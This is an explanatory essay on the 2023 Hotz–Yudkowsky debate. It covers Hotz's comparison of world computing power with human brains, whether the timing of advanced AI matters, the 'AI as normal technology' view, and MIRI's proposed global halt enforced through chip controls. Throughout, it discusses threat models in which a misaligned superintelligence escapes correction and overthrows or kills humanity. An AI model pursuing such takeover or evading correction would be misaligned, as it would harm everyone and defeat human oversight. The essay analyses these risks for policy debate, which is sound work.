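# Does the timing of advanced AI matter, and how does the world's AI computing power compare with human brains?

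## The 2023 debate and the numbers it made known

AI timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. People in the field use "advanced AI" to mean roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work; superintelligence is AI far beyond the best people. Those who fear that such systems could do great harm disagree about when they will arrive and whether the timing should change what anyone does now. One way to estimate a date is to compare how much computation a human brain performs with how much the world's machines can perform, and work out when the machines will catch up. Both disagreements came up in a public debate in August 2023, and the next day one of the debaters published a hardware comparison of this kind in a few lines of arithmetic.

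### The debate

On 15 August 2023, George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI safety for about 90 minutes, live on Twitter and YouTube. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated. The recording has about 202,000 views, according to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023).

Hotz is an American engineer who became known at 17, when he unlocked the original iPhone. He later broke the security of the PlayStation 3 and founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. In November 2022 he started tiny corp, which writes software for neural networks and sells computers to run them, so he thinks about computing power in terms of prices and delivery dates. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Astral Codex Ten's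 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2008 debate about the pace of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Agricultural or Industrial one.

Both debaters were pessimistic about AI. In June 2023, before the debate, the interviewer Lex Fridman asked Hotz whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI will almost surely kill everyone. Hotz said he did, though perhaps for a different reason (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He feared what people would do to each other with the machines. A little later he partly retracted this, saying AI would end society as we know it but probably not the species.

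In the debate, Hotz granted that an AI could improve its own design. But he called it an extraordinary claim that one could do so on a server farm, so fast that it would soon be able to kill everybody. Yudkowsky answered that his case did not need that speed, because a large enough gap between the machines and humans would be sufficient. About six minutes in, Hotz asked when this would happen. Yudkowsky said that the timing was much harder to know than the end point, though he expected human-level AI within their lifetimes. Hotz returned to the subject repeatedly over the next forty minutes, and Yudkowsky asked him why it mattered. Hotz said that knowing the date would help people decide when to act and tell them how long they have to prepare. Yudkowsky replied that the extra years would not rescue alignment research that he expects to fail anyway. According to a summary in the forum thread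 *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, Hotz had come to argue that no superintelligence could gain the power to kill humanity within ten years of 2023. Yudkowsky did not concede the ten years, but he said that his argument did not depend on them.

About a third of the way through the debate, Hotz remarked that humans collectively have far more computing power than computers do. Yudkowsky agreed but called the point misleading because people are so bad at combining their brainpower. Hotz published figures for the comparison in a blog post the next day.

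In that post Hotz wrote that all the machines in the world have 2 zettaFLOPS of computing power and all the humans have 160,000. He did not know whether machines or humans work together better and decided to "consider that a wash". He concluded that machines need 16 more doublings to match humans. Since the world makes about 0.5 zettaFLOPS of new computing power a year, he estimated that the machines' total doubles every four years. He therefore expected a slow and predictable rise of thinking machines, much like the earlier rise of machines that replaced muscle.

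### What the units measure

A FLOP, or "floating-point operation", is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Floating point is the way computers store such numbers. FLOP/s, which Hotz and many others write as FLOPS or flops, is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

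Discussions of AI use both quantities. A commenter on the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* follows the usual convention of measuring training compute, the total number of operations used to create a model, in FLOP. Inference, which is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, is measured in FLOP/s or in FLOP per token (a fragment of text, often a word). Hotz compared rates, so his calculation covers how much machines and people could think at any one moment, but not how much computation it takes to create a mind.

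The prefixes are the ordinary metric ones, each a thousand times the last:

| Unit | Operations per second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| teraFLOPS | 10¹² | One Nvidia A100 chip: 312 |
| petaFLOPS | 10¹⁵ | One human brain, by Hotz's estimate: 20 |
| exaFLOPS | 10¹⁸ | About 3,200 A100 chips: 1 |
| zettaFLOPS | 10²¹ | All machines in 2023, by Hotz's estimate: 2 |

One zettaFLOPS is thus a million petaFLOPS.

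A figure in FLOP/s means little unless the reader knows the number format. The format sets how many binary digits, or bits, a computer uses to store each number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A seller can therefore roughly double a chip's advertised speed by quoting the 8-bit figure instead of the 16-bit one.

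Hotz's figure for the brain implies a 16-bit number format. He measures computing power in persons. Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a 2023 podcast interview, gives "a person of compute" as roughly 20 petaFLOPS, or 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which would then have cost between $640,000 and $1 million. In *the tiny corp*, a set of slides about his company, Hotz listed the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS in a 16-bit format, and 64 times that is 19,968 teraFLOPS, or about 20 petaFLOPS. He named neither a format nor a source for the machines' 2 zettaFLOPS. If he was counting 8-bit operations there, the machines had only half as much computing power on the 16-bit scale and were one doubling further behind, which is a small correction to a gap of sixteen doublings.

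Peak speed is harder to interpret. Chip makers quote the rate at which a chip would work if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy, but they seldom are, because they must wait for data to arrive from memory. Hotz gave Latent Space the simple example of a program that multiplies A by B and then adds C. Naively written software fetches A and B, multiplies them, sends the product back to memory, and then fetches it again to add C. This extra trip to memory takes time but does no arithmetic. Better software does both the multiplication and the addition before sending the result back to memory.

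Software can matter more than hardware. In his slides, Hotz compared one Nvidia A100, at $10,450, with ten gaming cards from Nvidia's rival AMD, at $9,990 in total. The ten cards had a combined rated speed of 1,230 teraFLOPS, nearly four times that of the A100. Yet few people in machine learning used them, because the programs researchers relied on ran well only on Nvidia's chips. Hotz concluded that one maker's FLOPS do not equal another's. The same doubt applies to any total that adds up the rated speeds of the world's machines, including his own.

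Many analysts now count AI chips in H100-equivalents instead of quoting raw operations. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of such chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because AI companies now use them widely for inference, and the major laboratories also use them for training. It warns that real performance can differ from the paper specifications on which the unit is based. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit operations, so one zettaFLOPS is about half a million H100-equivalents. Hotz's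 total for all machines is about a million, if he meant 8-bit operations.

### Checking the sum

Hotz did not show how he reached 160,000 zettaFLOPS, but his person of compute gives exactly that for a world of 8 billion people. The whole calculation then runs as follows:

1. All human brains: 8 × 10⁹ people times 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, or 160,000 zettaFLOPS.
2. The gap: 1.6 × 10²⁶ divided by the machines' 2 × 10²¹ is 80,000.
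3. Doublings: 2 multiplied by itself 16 times is 65,536, and 17 times is 131,072, so a factor of 80,000 takes about 16.3 doublings.
4. Years: 16 doublings at four years each make 64 years, which leads from 2023 to 2087.

Hotz stopped short of the last step and left his readers to multiply.

Hotz's multiplication is correct, but his four-year doubling time is not quite right, even on his own assumptions. He divided a stock of 2 zettaFLOPS by a yearly output of 0.5, which gives the time to the first doubling if output stays fixed. The next doubling would then take eight years and the one after that sixteen, and the machines would need some 320,000 years to match human brains. Hotz saw this, and added that he was assuming production keeps up in percentage terms. In that case the stock grows by a quarter each year and doubles about every 3.1 years. On his inputs, the machines would match human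 brains about 51 years after 2023.

Hotz's figures for the economy are similarly loose. World output grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Hotz wrote that machines double ten times faster, which would be about every 2.3 years, and imagined an economy that doubles every two years.

The computing power of AI chips has grown much faster than the world's computing power would if it doubled every three or four years. At that slower rate, none of the points above would matter much. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power, whereas with a four-year doubling time they would make up only 29%. The figure of 20 petaFLOPS per person is also open to doubt. The commenter who distinguished FLOP from FLOP/s assumed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person and got 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for all of humanity, a twentieth of Hotz's total.

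If a brain needs 20 petaFLOPS, as in Hotz's figures, then the 2 zettaFLOPS of 2023 amounted to 100,000 brain-equivalents, where one brain-equivalent is enough computing power to do what one brain does. On that reading, the world already had the hardware for that many artificial people and lacked only the software. Hotz instead compared all machines with all humans, and that choice matters as much as any of his numbers. His comparison is useful for asking which side could do more work in total, but less useful for asking when the first machine will be able to do what a person does.

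### Timelines, and two questions in one

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded much of the research on this subject, uses "AI timelines" to mean when AI systems will be able to perform various tasks that humans can perform. A machine may write good software years before it can run a company or repair a roof, so two people who give different dates may only have different tasks in mind.

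Even when the task is clear, a single year is a poor answer. USENIX's *George Hotz*, a biography for a 2016 conference, reports his belief that "we have about 19 years left on this planet", which points to the middle of the 2030s. It is unclear from that number whether he thought 2034 was nearly safe or 2025 already carried a fair risk. By the time of the debate he was giving a range, and conceded that systems more capable than humans at everything would exist in 15 to 50 years. A range is better, but it doesn't show how likely he thought each part of it was. A full answer gives probabilities for different years, such as (with invented figures) a 10% chance by 2030, an even chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Two forecasters can agree on the even-chance year and still disagree sharply about the next five years, which anyone deciding on precautions today needs to know about.

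Hotz evidently expected advanced AI to arrive before machines' total computing power caught up with humanity's. His calculation put that point 64 years away, well beyond the far end of his range, and even the corrected figure of 51 years falls just outside it.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two men never isolated their disagreements, and on timing he was right. They were arguing about both whether the date of advanced AI matters for safety and whether anyone can predict it, for instance by comparing the computing power of machines and brains. These questions are independent. Someone could think that timing matters enormously but that counting zettaFLOPS reveals nothing about it, or accept all sixteen doublings and still agree with Yudkowsky that they make no difference to the outcome. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*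 argues that Hotz was right about the importance of timelines, but that he never dealt with the objection that nobody can predict them and instead went from not knowing the date to assuming it was many decades away. The zettaFLOPS calculation offers a reason for that assumption, but Hotz needed a separate argument for why the date matters.

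## The view that timing decides what should be done

Hotz's simplest reason for wanting a date was that time lets people solve alignment. A problem that would be fatal next year might be routine after thirty years of research, if the research makes progress. Yudkowsky doubted that it would.

Hotz also said that with a date, people would know when to shut an AI system down. If they stop too early, they give up whatever good the machines would have done, and if they wait too long, they may no longer be able to stop. Yudkowsky replied that nobody will know exactly when advanced AI is about to arrive. But Hotz's argument doesn't need an exact date if machines improve slowly enough for people to watch them and stop at the first sign of trouble.

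His third reason was that politicians will want to know, before they act, whether superintelligence is 1, 10 or 1,000 years away, and he said they will be right to ask. With one year left, a government could do little except switch off existing data centres. With ten, it could fund research, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty. With a thousand, it would have almost no reason to act. Yudkowsky confirmed that he would ask for international control over AI chips, and both men agreed that a central body with that power sounded terrifying. Such a measure is much easier to justify if the danger is expected next year rather than next century.

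### How fast is too fast

Hotz's other reason was about speed, and he returned to it in his blog post the next day. He argued that economies already double and most people are glad of it, so the question is how fast is too fast. He thought an economy that doubled every day would be scary, but one that doubled every two years sounded "awesome" to him. He got the two-year figure by assuming that machines will gradually take over the world's work, so output will eventually grow at the machines' pace.

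If a legislature takes a year to pass a law, an economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% in the meantime. An economy that doubles every day grows a thousandfold in ten days and a billionfold in thirty, too fast for any court, school or parliament to respond to anything that happens in it.

Still, a two-year doubling is far outside anyone's experience. At that pace, world output would grow 512-fold in 18 years. He showed that daily doubling would be unmanageable, but not that people could manage a doubling every two years. A limit lies somewhere between the two, and he offered no way to find it. Yudkowsky asked instead what would be growing. He thought it would be bad for weapons, viruses and computer chips to multiply out of control, and that almost all other growth would be great, but a growth rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

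If machines' computing power must grow 80,000-fold to match humanity's, it has to double sixteen times, and people can watch each doubling. Hotz also had a physical reason to expect no short cut. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a robot cannot reproduce unless it carries its own chip factory, and that nobody is close to building one that does. More machine intelligence therefore requires more factories, which take years to build and which governments can count. In the same interview, he described the danger as an amount of computation. He said that one humanity's worth of intelligence now goes into making online videos, and that once a hundred humanities' worth does, "you're done". If danger begins at a certain level of computing power, people need to know when machines will reach it.

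This support is weaker than it looks, partly because steady doubling, though gradual, is harder to see in its early stages. By Hotz's figures, machines would have only about 1.3% of humanity's computing power after ten doublings, or forty years, but would match it 25 years later. A government that waited for machines' share to become significant before acting would see very little for most of that period.

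The size of the gap also matters much less than the doubling time. Machines that doubled every day would close an 80,000-fold gap in 17 days. The gap therefore leaves much time only if growth is slow, which Hotz has to assume because the gap cannot show it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a prediction about AI's visible approach that could be tested against economic statistics. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and to double over eight years before it doubles in two. If he is right, anyone who reads the statistics will see Hotz's two-year economy coming. That warning would not make it safe, and Astral Codex Ten adds that the growth might show up only in GDP "as measured by AIs, after humans have been wiped out".

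### AI as normal technology

The Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more scholarly case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They do not mean that its effects will be minor.

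They divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. People and firms start using the products, and eventually whole organisations, and sometimes laws and customs, change to suit them. Something different limits the speed of each stage.

Where mistakes are dangerous, the need for testing limits how quickly AI can be put to use. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on doctors having already suspected it. Learning from the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing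 against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because practice on public roads puts people at risk.

Reorganisation can take even longer. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

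Hotz and the two Princeton researchers thus expect slow change for different reasons. Hotz relies on a shortage of hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and risks arise mainly when people put AI to use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position. They care about how quickly the rest of the world uses advanced AI, and little about when a laboratory first builds it. This makes theirs the stronger version of the argument from slowness, because a sudden advance in the laboratory would refute Hotz's version but not theirs.

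Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, so they recommend a policy they call resilience, which means building up society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. It includes early-warning systems, better-defended software and more technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They grant that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, they argue, nonproliferation concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a single barrier that a leak or a cheaper training method could break. Downloadable models strengthen many defenders, though they would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting these models cautiously and being ready to change course if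 AI develops differently than they expect.

Hotz's view of hardware fits badly with this policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Hotz's account treats chips as such a bottleneck. If he is right, governments can count and control chips, which makes nonproliferation look more feasible. But a chip shortage will not hold dangerous capabilities back for long if Kapoor and Narayanan are right.

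### What changed in 2026

They wrote that essay in reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, because economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. He did not accept that the risks were normal, and thought cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary government action.

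Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, because attackers can do harm without retraining staff or reorganising a company. They said safety depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They accepted that restricting the newest models might give defenders more time, but only a few months, because open models follow closely behind.

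That answer limits how much slow change can improve safety. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. These organisations also adopt new technology slowly, for the reasons given in the original essay. Attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the product and train its staff, so slow adoption leaves the hospital exposed for longer.

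The two have also narrowed their claim about speed. The 2025 guide presented the thesis as true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on their power lie outside the systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, as a possible cause. He was not very worried about this, and said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

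In November 2026 he and Kapoor went a little further than in 2025, when they had told readers not to worry so much about the speed of development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. They still think that human organisations will set the pace, and they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. But they also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and they want early warning of an acceleration in the laboratory.

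In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research alone. Other evidence suggests that AI development has sped up with people still in charge. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code. METR stressed that this share was uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence. Doubling the pace is a step towards the discontinuity that Narayanan had in mind, but falls short of it.

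*AI is Not Normal Technology* had already accepted that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but objected that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The first forty years of Hotz's sixteen doublings would look uneventful whether or not an upheaval followed.

### A late date and slow growth

Hotz argued for both a late date and slow growth, but either could be true without the other. If advanced AI arrived in 2090 and went from useless to overwhelming within a week, researchers would have had decades to work on alignment, but nobody would have seen the danger building or had time to shut anything down. If it arrived in 2027 and improved slowly for twenty years, researchers would have had little time beforehand, but they could study real systems while those systems were still weak, and governments could pass laws in response to what they saw.

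Having time to solve alignment in advance therefore depends on advanced AI arriving late. The hope that people will notice trouble and stop, or that institutions will adapt as they go, depends on slow growth, whenever advanced AI arrives. But slow growth helps only if it starts well below the dangerous level. If machines are one doubling short of that level, even a doubling time of four years leaves only four years to respond.

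The conclusion that governments can leave the matter alone for now depends on both premises. The date must be late enough that nothing goes badly wrong during the wait, and growth must be slow enough for governments to act on the warning. Governments also need time to prepare. If a treaty and a working inspectorate would take twenty years, a danger thirty years away leaves ten years to spare, but the ten years without superintelligence that Hotz forecasts would not be enough.

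A late date may also just move the danger to people who are now children or not yet born. Hotz argued in the debate that superintelligent machines would have easier targets than him. He said they might first take the other planets or build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around the sun that captures its energy. Near the end of the debate, Patel, the moderator, asked Hotz why the machines would not then kill him. Hotz said that this would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky replied that exponential growth does not work that way.

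Hotz's answer explains why he is not worried for himself, but it gives nobody else a reason to think a later catastrophe would be less bad. A better answer would have been that later generations will know more and so have a better chance of surviving. This repeats his point about alignment, though, and it holds only if people work on the problem in the meantime instead of each generation leaving it to the next.

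By his figures, the danger could also arrive within the lifetimes of people now living. A child born on the day of the debate would be 64 when machines matched humanity's computing power. If the machines' computing power kept doubling every four years, it would reach a hundred times humanity's about 27 years later.

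## The view that the date makes little difference

Yudkowsky's replies to Hotz were short, but he has defended the position behind them for years. He thinks it is far easier to predict that superintelligence will arrive than to predict when. He also thinks the danger comes from how far machines surpass people, however long that takes, and he does not expect alignment research to succeed before then on any likely schedule. If he is right about all of this, learning the date would not change what a government should already be doing.

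### The end point and the gap

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticized forecasts based on the brain's computing power and argued that it is easier to predict that general AI will be built than to predict when. He expects people to build it eventually because human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, and people keep trying to build it and making some progress. To predict the year, a forecaster would also have to know how fast chips and AI methods will improve, and how much computing power the methods available at the time will need. A mistake about any of these would make the predicted year wrong without undermining the prediction that general AI will eventually be built.

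He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the physicist Leo Szilard as an example in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Szilard was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Even he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The warning was useful without the date, although the fear that Germany might get a bomb first was a judgement about time, and it gave the Americans a reason to hurry.

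A forecast without a date is hard to test because it can never turn out to be late. Paul Christiano raised this problem in a written conversation in September 2021 with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He complained that Yudkowsky expected AI to be unlike earlier technologies but offered no short-term predictions that would show it. Yudkowsky compared asking for such predictions to asking how *Homo erectus* affected the climate. The comparison explains why there might be no early signs, but other people still have little they can check.

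The two men were closer on the gap in ability. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz brought up the game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people voting on their moves, and said the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, however long they practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. It makes no difference to someone playing Stockfish today whether the program improved over thirty years or overnight. Christiano likewise considered the alignment problem almost independent of how fast AI improves, but he added that fast improvement makes preparation more useful.

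### No fire alarm

Hotz's plan to switch the machines off in time requires people to agree that the time has come. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, Yudkowsky argued that people will never agree on this. ("Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means roughly the same as advanced AI.)

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that soon began filling with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look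 calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. Smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too and nobody will think them foolish.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that advanced AI is coming, but none that everyone will treat as an alarm, because people can always explain an achievement away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Leading researchers had written that they would believe advanced AI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a system's intelligence really impressed them. Yudkowsky replied that work at the frontier always feels difficult, because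 nobody pays experts to do what a student can do in a week. He thought that by the time the other two conditions held, advanced AI would be built or nearly built.

In Yudkowsky's historical cases, people misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. (Yudkowsky and Soares now give Wright's figure as a thousand years.) In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. By then Fermi knew exactly how close it was, but physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades off. Yudkowsky concludes that an invention's date depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges it by what they themselves don't know how to do.

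He chose inventions that arrived early, and he admits that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. The cases therefore show that an expert's feeling that something is far off is weak evidence that it is, but they don't show that advanced AI is close. Fermi's 90% also left a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong, which is enough to act on when the result might be an atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky therefore thinks that people who wait for a date will act too late. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years and people start thinking about it that day. He expects those who postpone alignment work until AI is better understood to postpone it again next year. In MIRI's early days, people who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He also doubts that a clearer signal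 would help, because a society that ignores thirty years' notice is unlikely to become competent when told it has only five years left.

Nine years later, the essay has held up fairly well. ChatGPT impressed hundreds of millions of people in conversation, and they still disagree about what that means. But Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that prestigious heads of AI research groups would keep dismissing talk of extinction until the end. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had become respectable to warn of the danger, though the signatories continued to develop AI.

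### What the book asks for

MIRI published *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* on 16 September 2025, the day the book came out. The prediction in the book's title has no date. *Book Review* explains that it applies to any superintelligence that people build with roughly today's methods, in a world much like today's.

In *Resources for Chapter 13*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has instead asked for a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two authors sketch how a ban might work in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which they offer as a first draft:

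- Governments would stop the production of new AI chips. Few companies can make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds one of the key machines. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to copy this supply chain.
- Inspectors would track existing chips and allow them to run only weaker systems. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, so it is hard to hide. Even 10,000 chips inside a mountain would need about a tanker of diesel a day.
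- Governments would outlaw research that makes AI more capable, because better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a treaty along these lines, with an international body to enforce it. One of his reasons was the need for time to develop safe methods.

### Testing the argument

The case for halting whatever the date can be put like this:

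1. Unless governments prevent it, someone will eventually build superintelligence.
2. If they use anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.
3. Nobody is on course to find safe methods first.
4. Nobody can know the date in advance, and no agreed warning will come.
5. Governments should therefore halt development now, whatever the date.

The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is the most disputed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects in its review of the book that nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The date also matters because the claim is limited to AI built with methods like today's. A system built in 2028 will probably use such methods, but nobody can say the same of one built in 2090.

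Yudkowsky and Soares defend their pessimism about alignment in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* They compare the field to alchemy in 1100, when having half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold was no more promising than having one, because nobody understood the subject well enough for any of them to work. They also cite OceanGate, the company whose submersible imploded in 2023 on a dive to the *Titanic*. A year earlier, passengers had heard a loud bang, and sensors had then recorded a lasting change in the hull. Nobody at the company understood what the reading meant, and the dives continued.

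Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that models have improved in small steps, so researchers can improve the safeguards along with them. That is a good reason to expect progress on systems that people can still correct, but a weaker reason to expect it on the first system they can't correct, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is in between, with a rough guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done and that the problem is solvable but not on track to be solved in time.

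If that guess is roughly right, the date matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs forty more years. Superintelligence in 2030 would then be no worse than in 2050, since both are too early, but 2080 would leave enough time. The date stops mattering only if every plausible date is too early.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason in principle why humanity could not build an aligned superintelligence with better understanding and different tools, and they say existing models could keep researchers busy for decades. They also concede on the book's website that no monitoring regime can last forever, and suggest that making humans smarter could help solve the alignment problem. They are therefore asking for years in which to work on it.

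They doubt that years of ordinary AI development would help. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct an AI also helps them make a more powerful one, and that the power would come long before a solution to alignment. On this view, what matters is whether alignment or superintelligence comes first. If superintelligence arrives late only because research has gone slowly, alignment will probably be late as well. A halt is meant to break that link by stopping research on more powerful AI while alignment research continues. This is a coherent answer to Hotz, but it concerns how people spend the time and does not show that the amount of time is unimportant.

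The date can matter even if nobody knows it. A reader of the fire alarm essay compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 comes up. A 1 is 99.4% likely to appear within a hundred rolls, but it comes without warning. So far this supports Yudkowsky, but anyone deciding whether to risk three more rolls needs to know how many sides the die has. The chance of a 1 in those rolls is 14% with twenty sides and about 0.15% with two thousand, though neither die gives any warning.

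People who cannot name the year advanced AI will arrive can still roughly estimate the chance of it arriving in any given year, and that estimate should affect what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of judgement themselves when they write that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off, and that humanity should react soon because time may be short. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* goes further and recommends acting as if AGI could arrive within months. That makes sense as a reason for caution, but anyone who took it literally would abandon every project that would take longer, including most treaties.

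### When to ask for a halt

Someone who accepts that a halt will be needed may still think it is too early to ask for one. In a 2024 discussion, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, one commenter imagined a huge campaign to stop the release of GPT-5. The campaign fails and nothing terrible happens. The same happens with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and by the time a dangerous system comes along, people ridicule the idea of a pause. The commenter preferred to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger.

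The post that began the discussion argued that a pause could be worthwhile even at low risk. If a five-year pause cut the chance of ruin from 5% to 4%, it would be better overall, despite the preventable deaths during the pause. In a world of 8 billion people, one percentage point is 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent more than a quarter of all deaths during those five years to outweigh the benefit of the pause, even without counting future generations. But how much a pause reduces the risk depends on when it happens, since five years without AI research in the 1950s would not have taught anyone how to align a modern language model.

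One of Yudkowsky and Soares's answers is in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, which compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in fog. They argue that nobody can plan to stop just before AI becomes uncontrollable, because nobody knows at what point that happens. They note that chimpanzee brains resemble human ones but are about a quarter of the size, and that an outside observer could not have told from the brains alone which species would walk on the moon. This uncertainty also counts against a compromise that some researchers favour, which is to stop development once a model passes set tests of dangerous ability. Such a rule needs no date, but it works only if the tests trigger early enough.

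*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that governments will sign once they understand that the technology would kill them too. That may be true, but Hotz was right that leaders will ask when the threat will arrive, and they would surely find it easier to take seriously if they expected it within their own terms of office.

Supporters of a halt don't expect a disaster to bring one about. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, considers which events might persuade governments to act. An engineered pandemic would frighten people, but investigators might never trace it to AI, and governments would probably want more AI to fight it. A cyberattack on a power grid might also lead them to buy AI defences. The essay concludes that an event that produces the right response may never come. This is a serious objection to waiting for one, but it also suggests that winning support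 for a halt beforehand will be hard.

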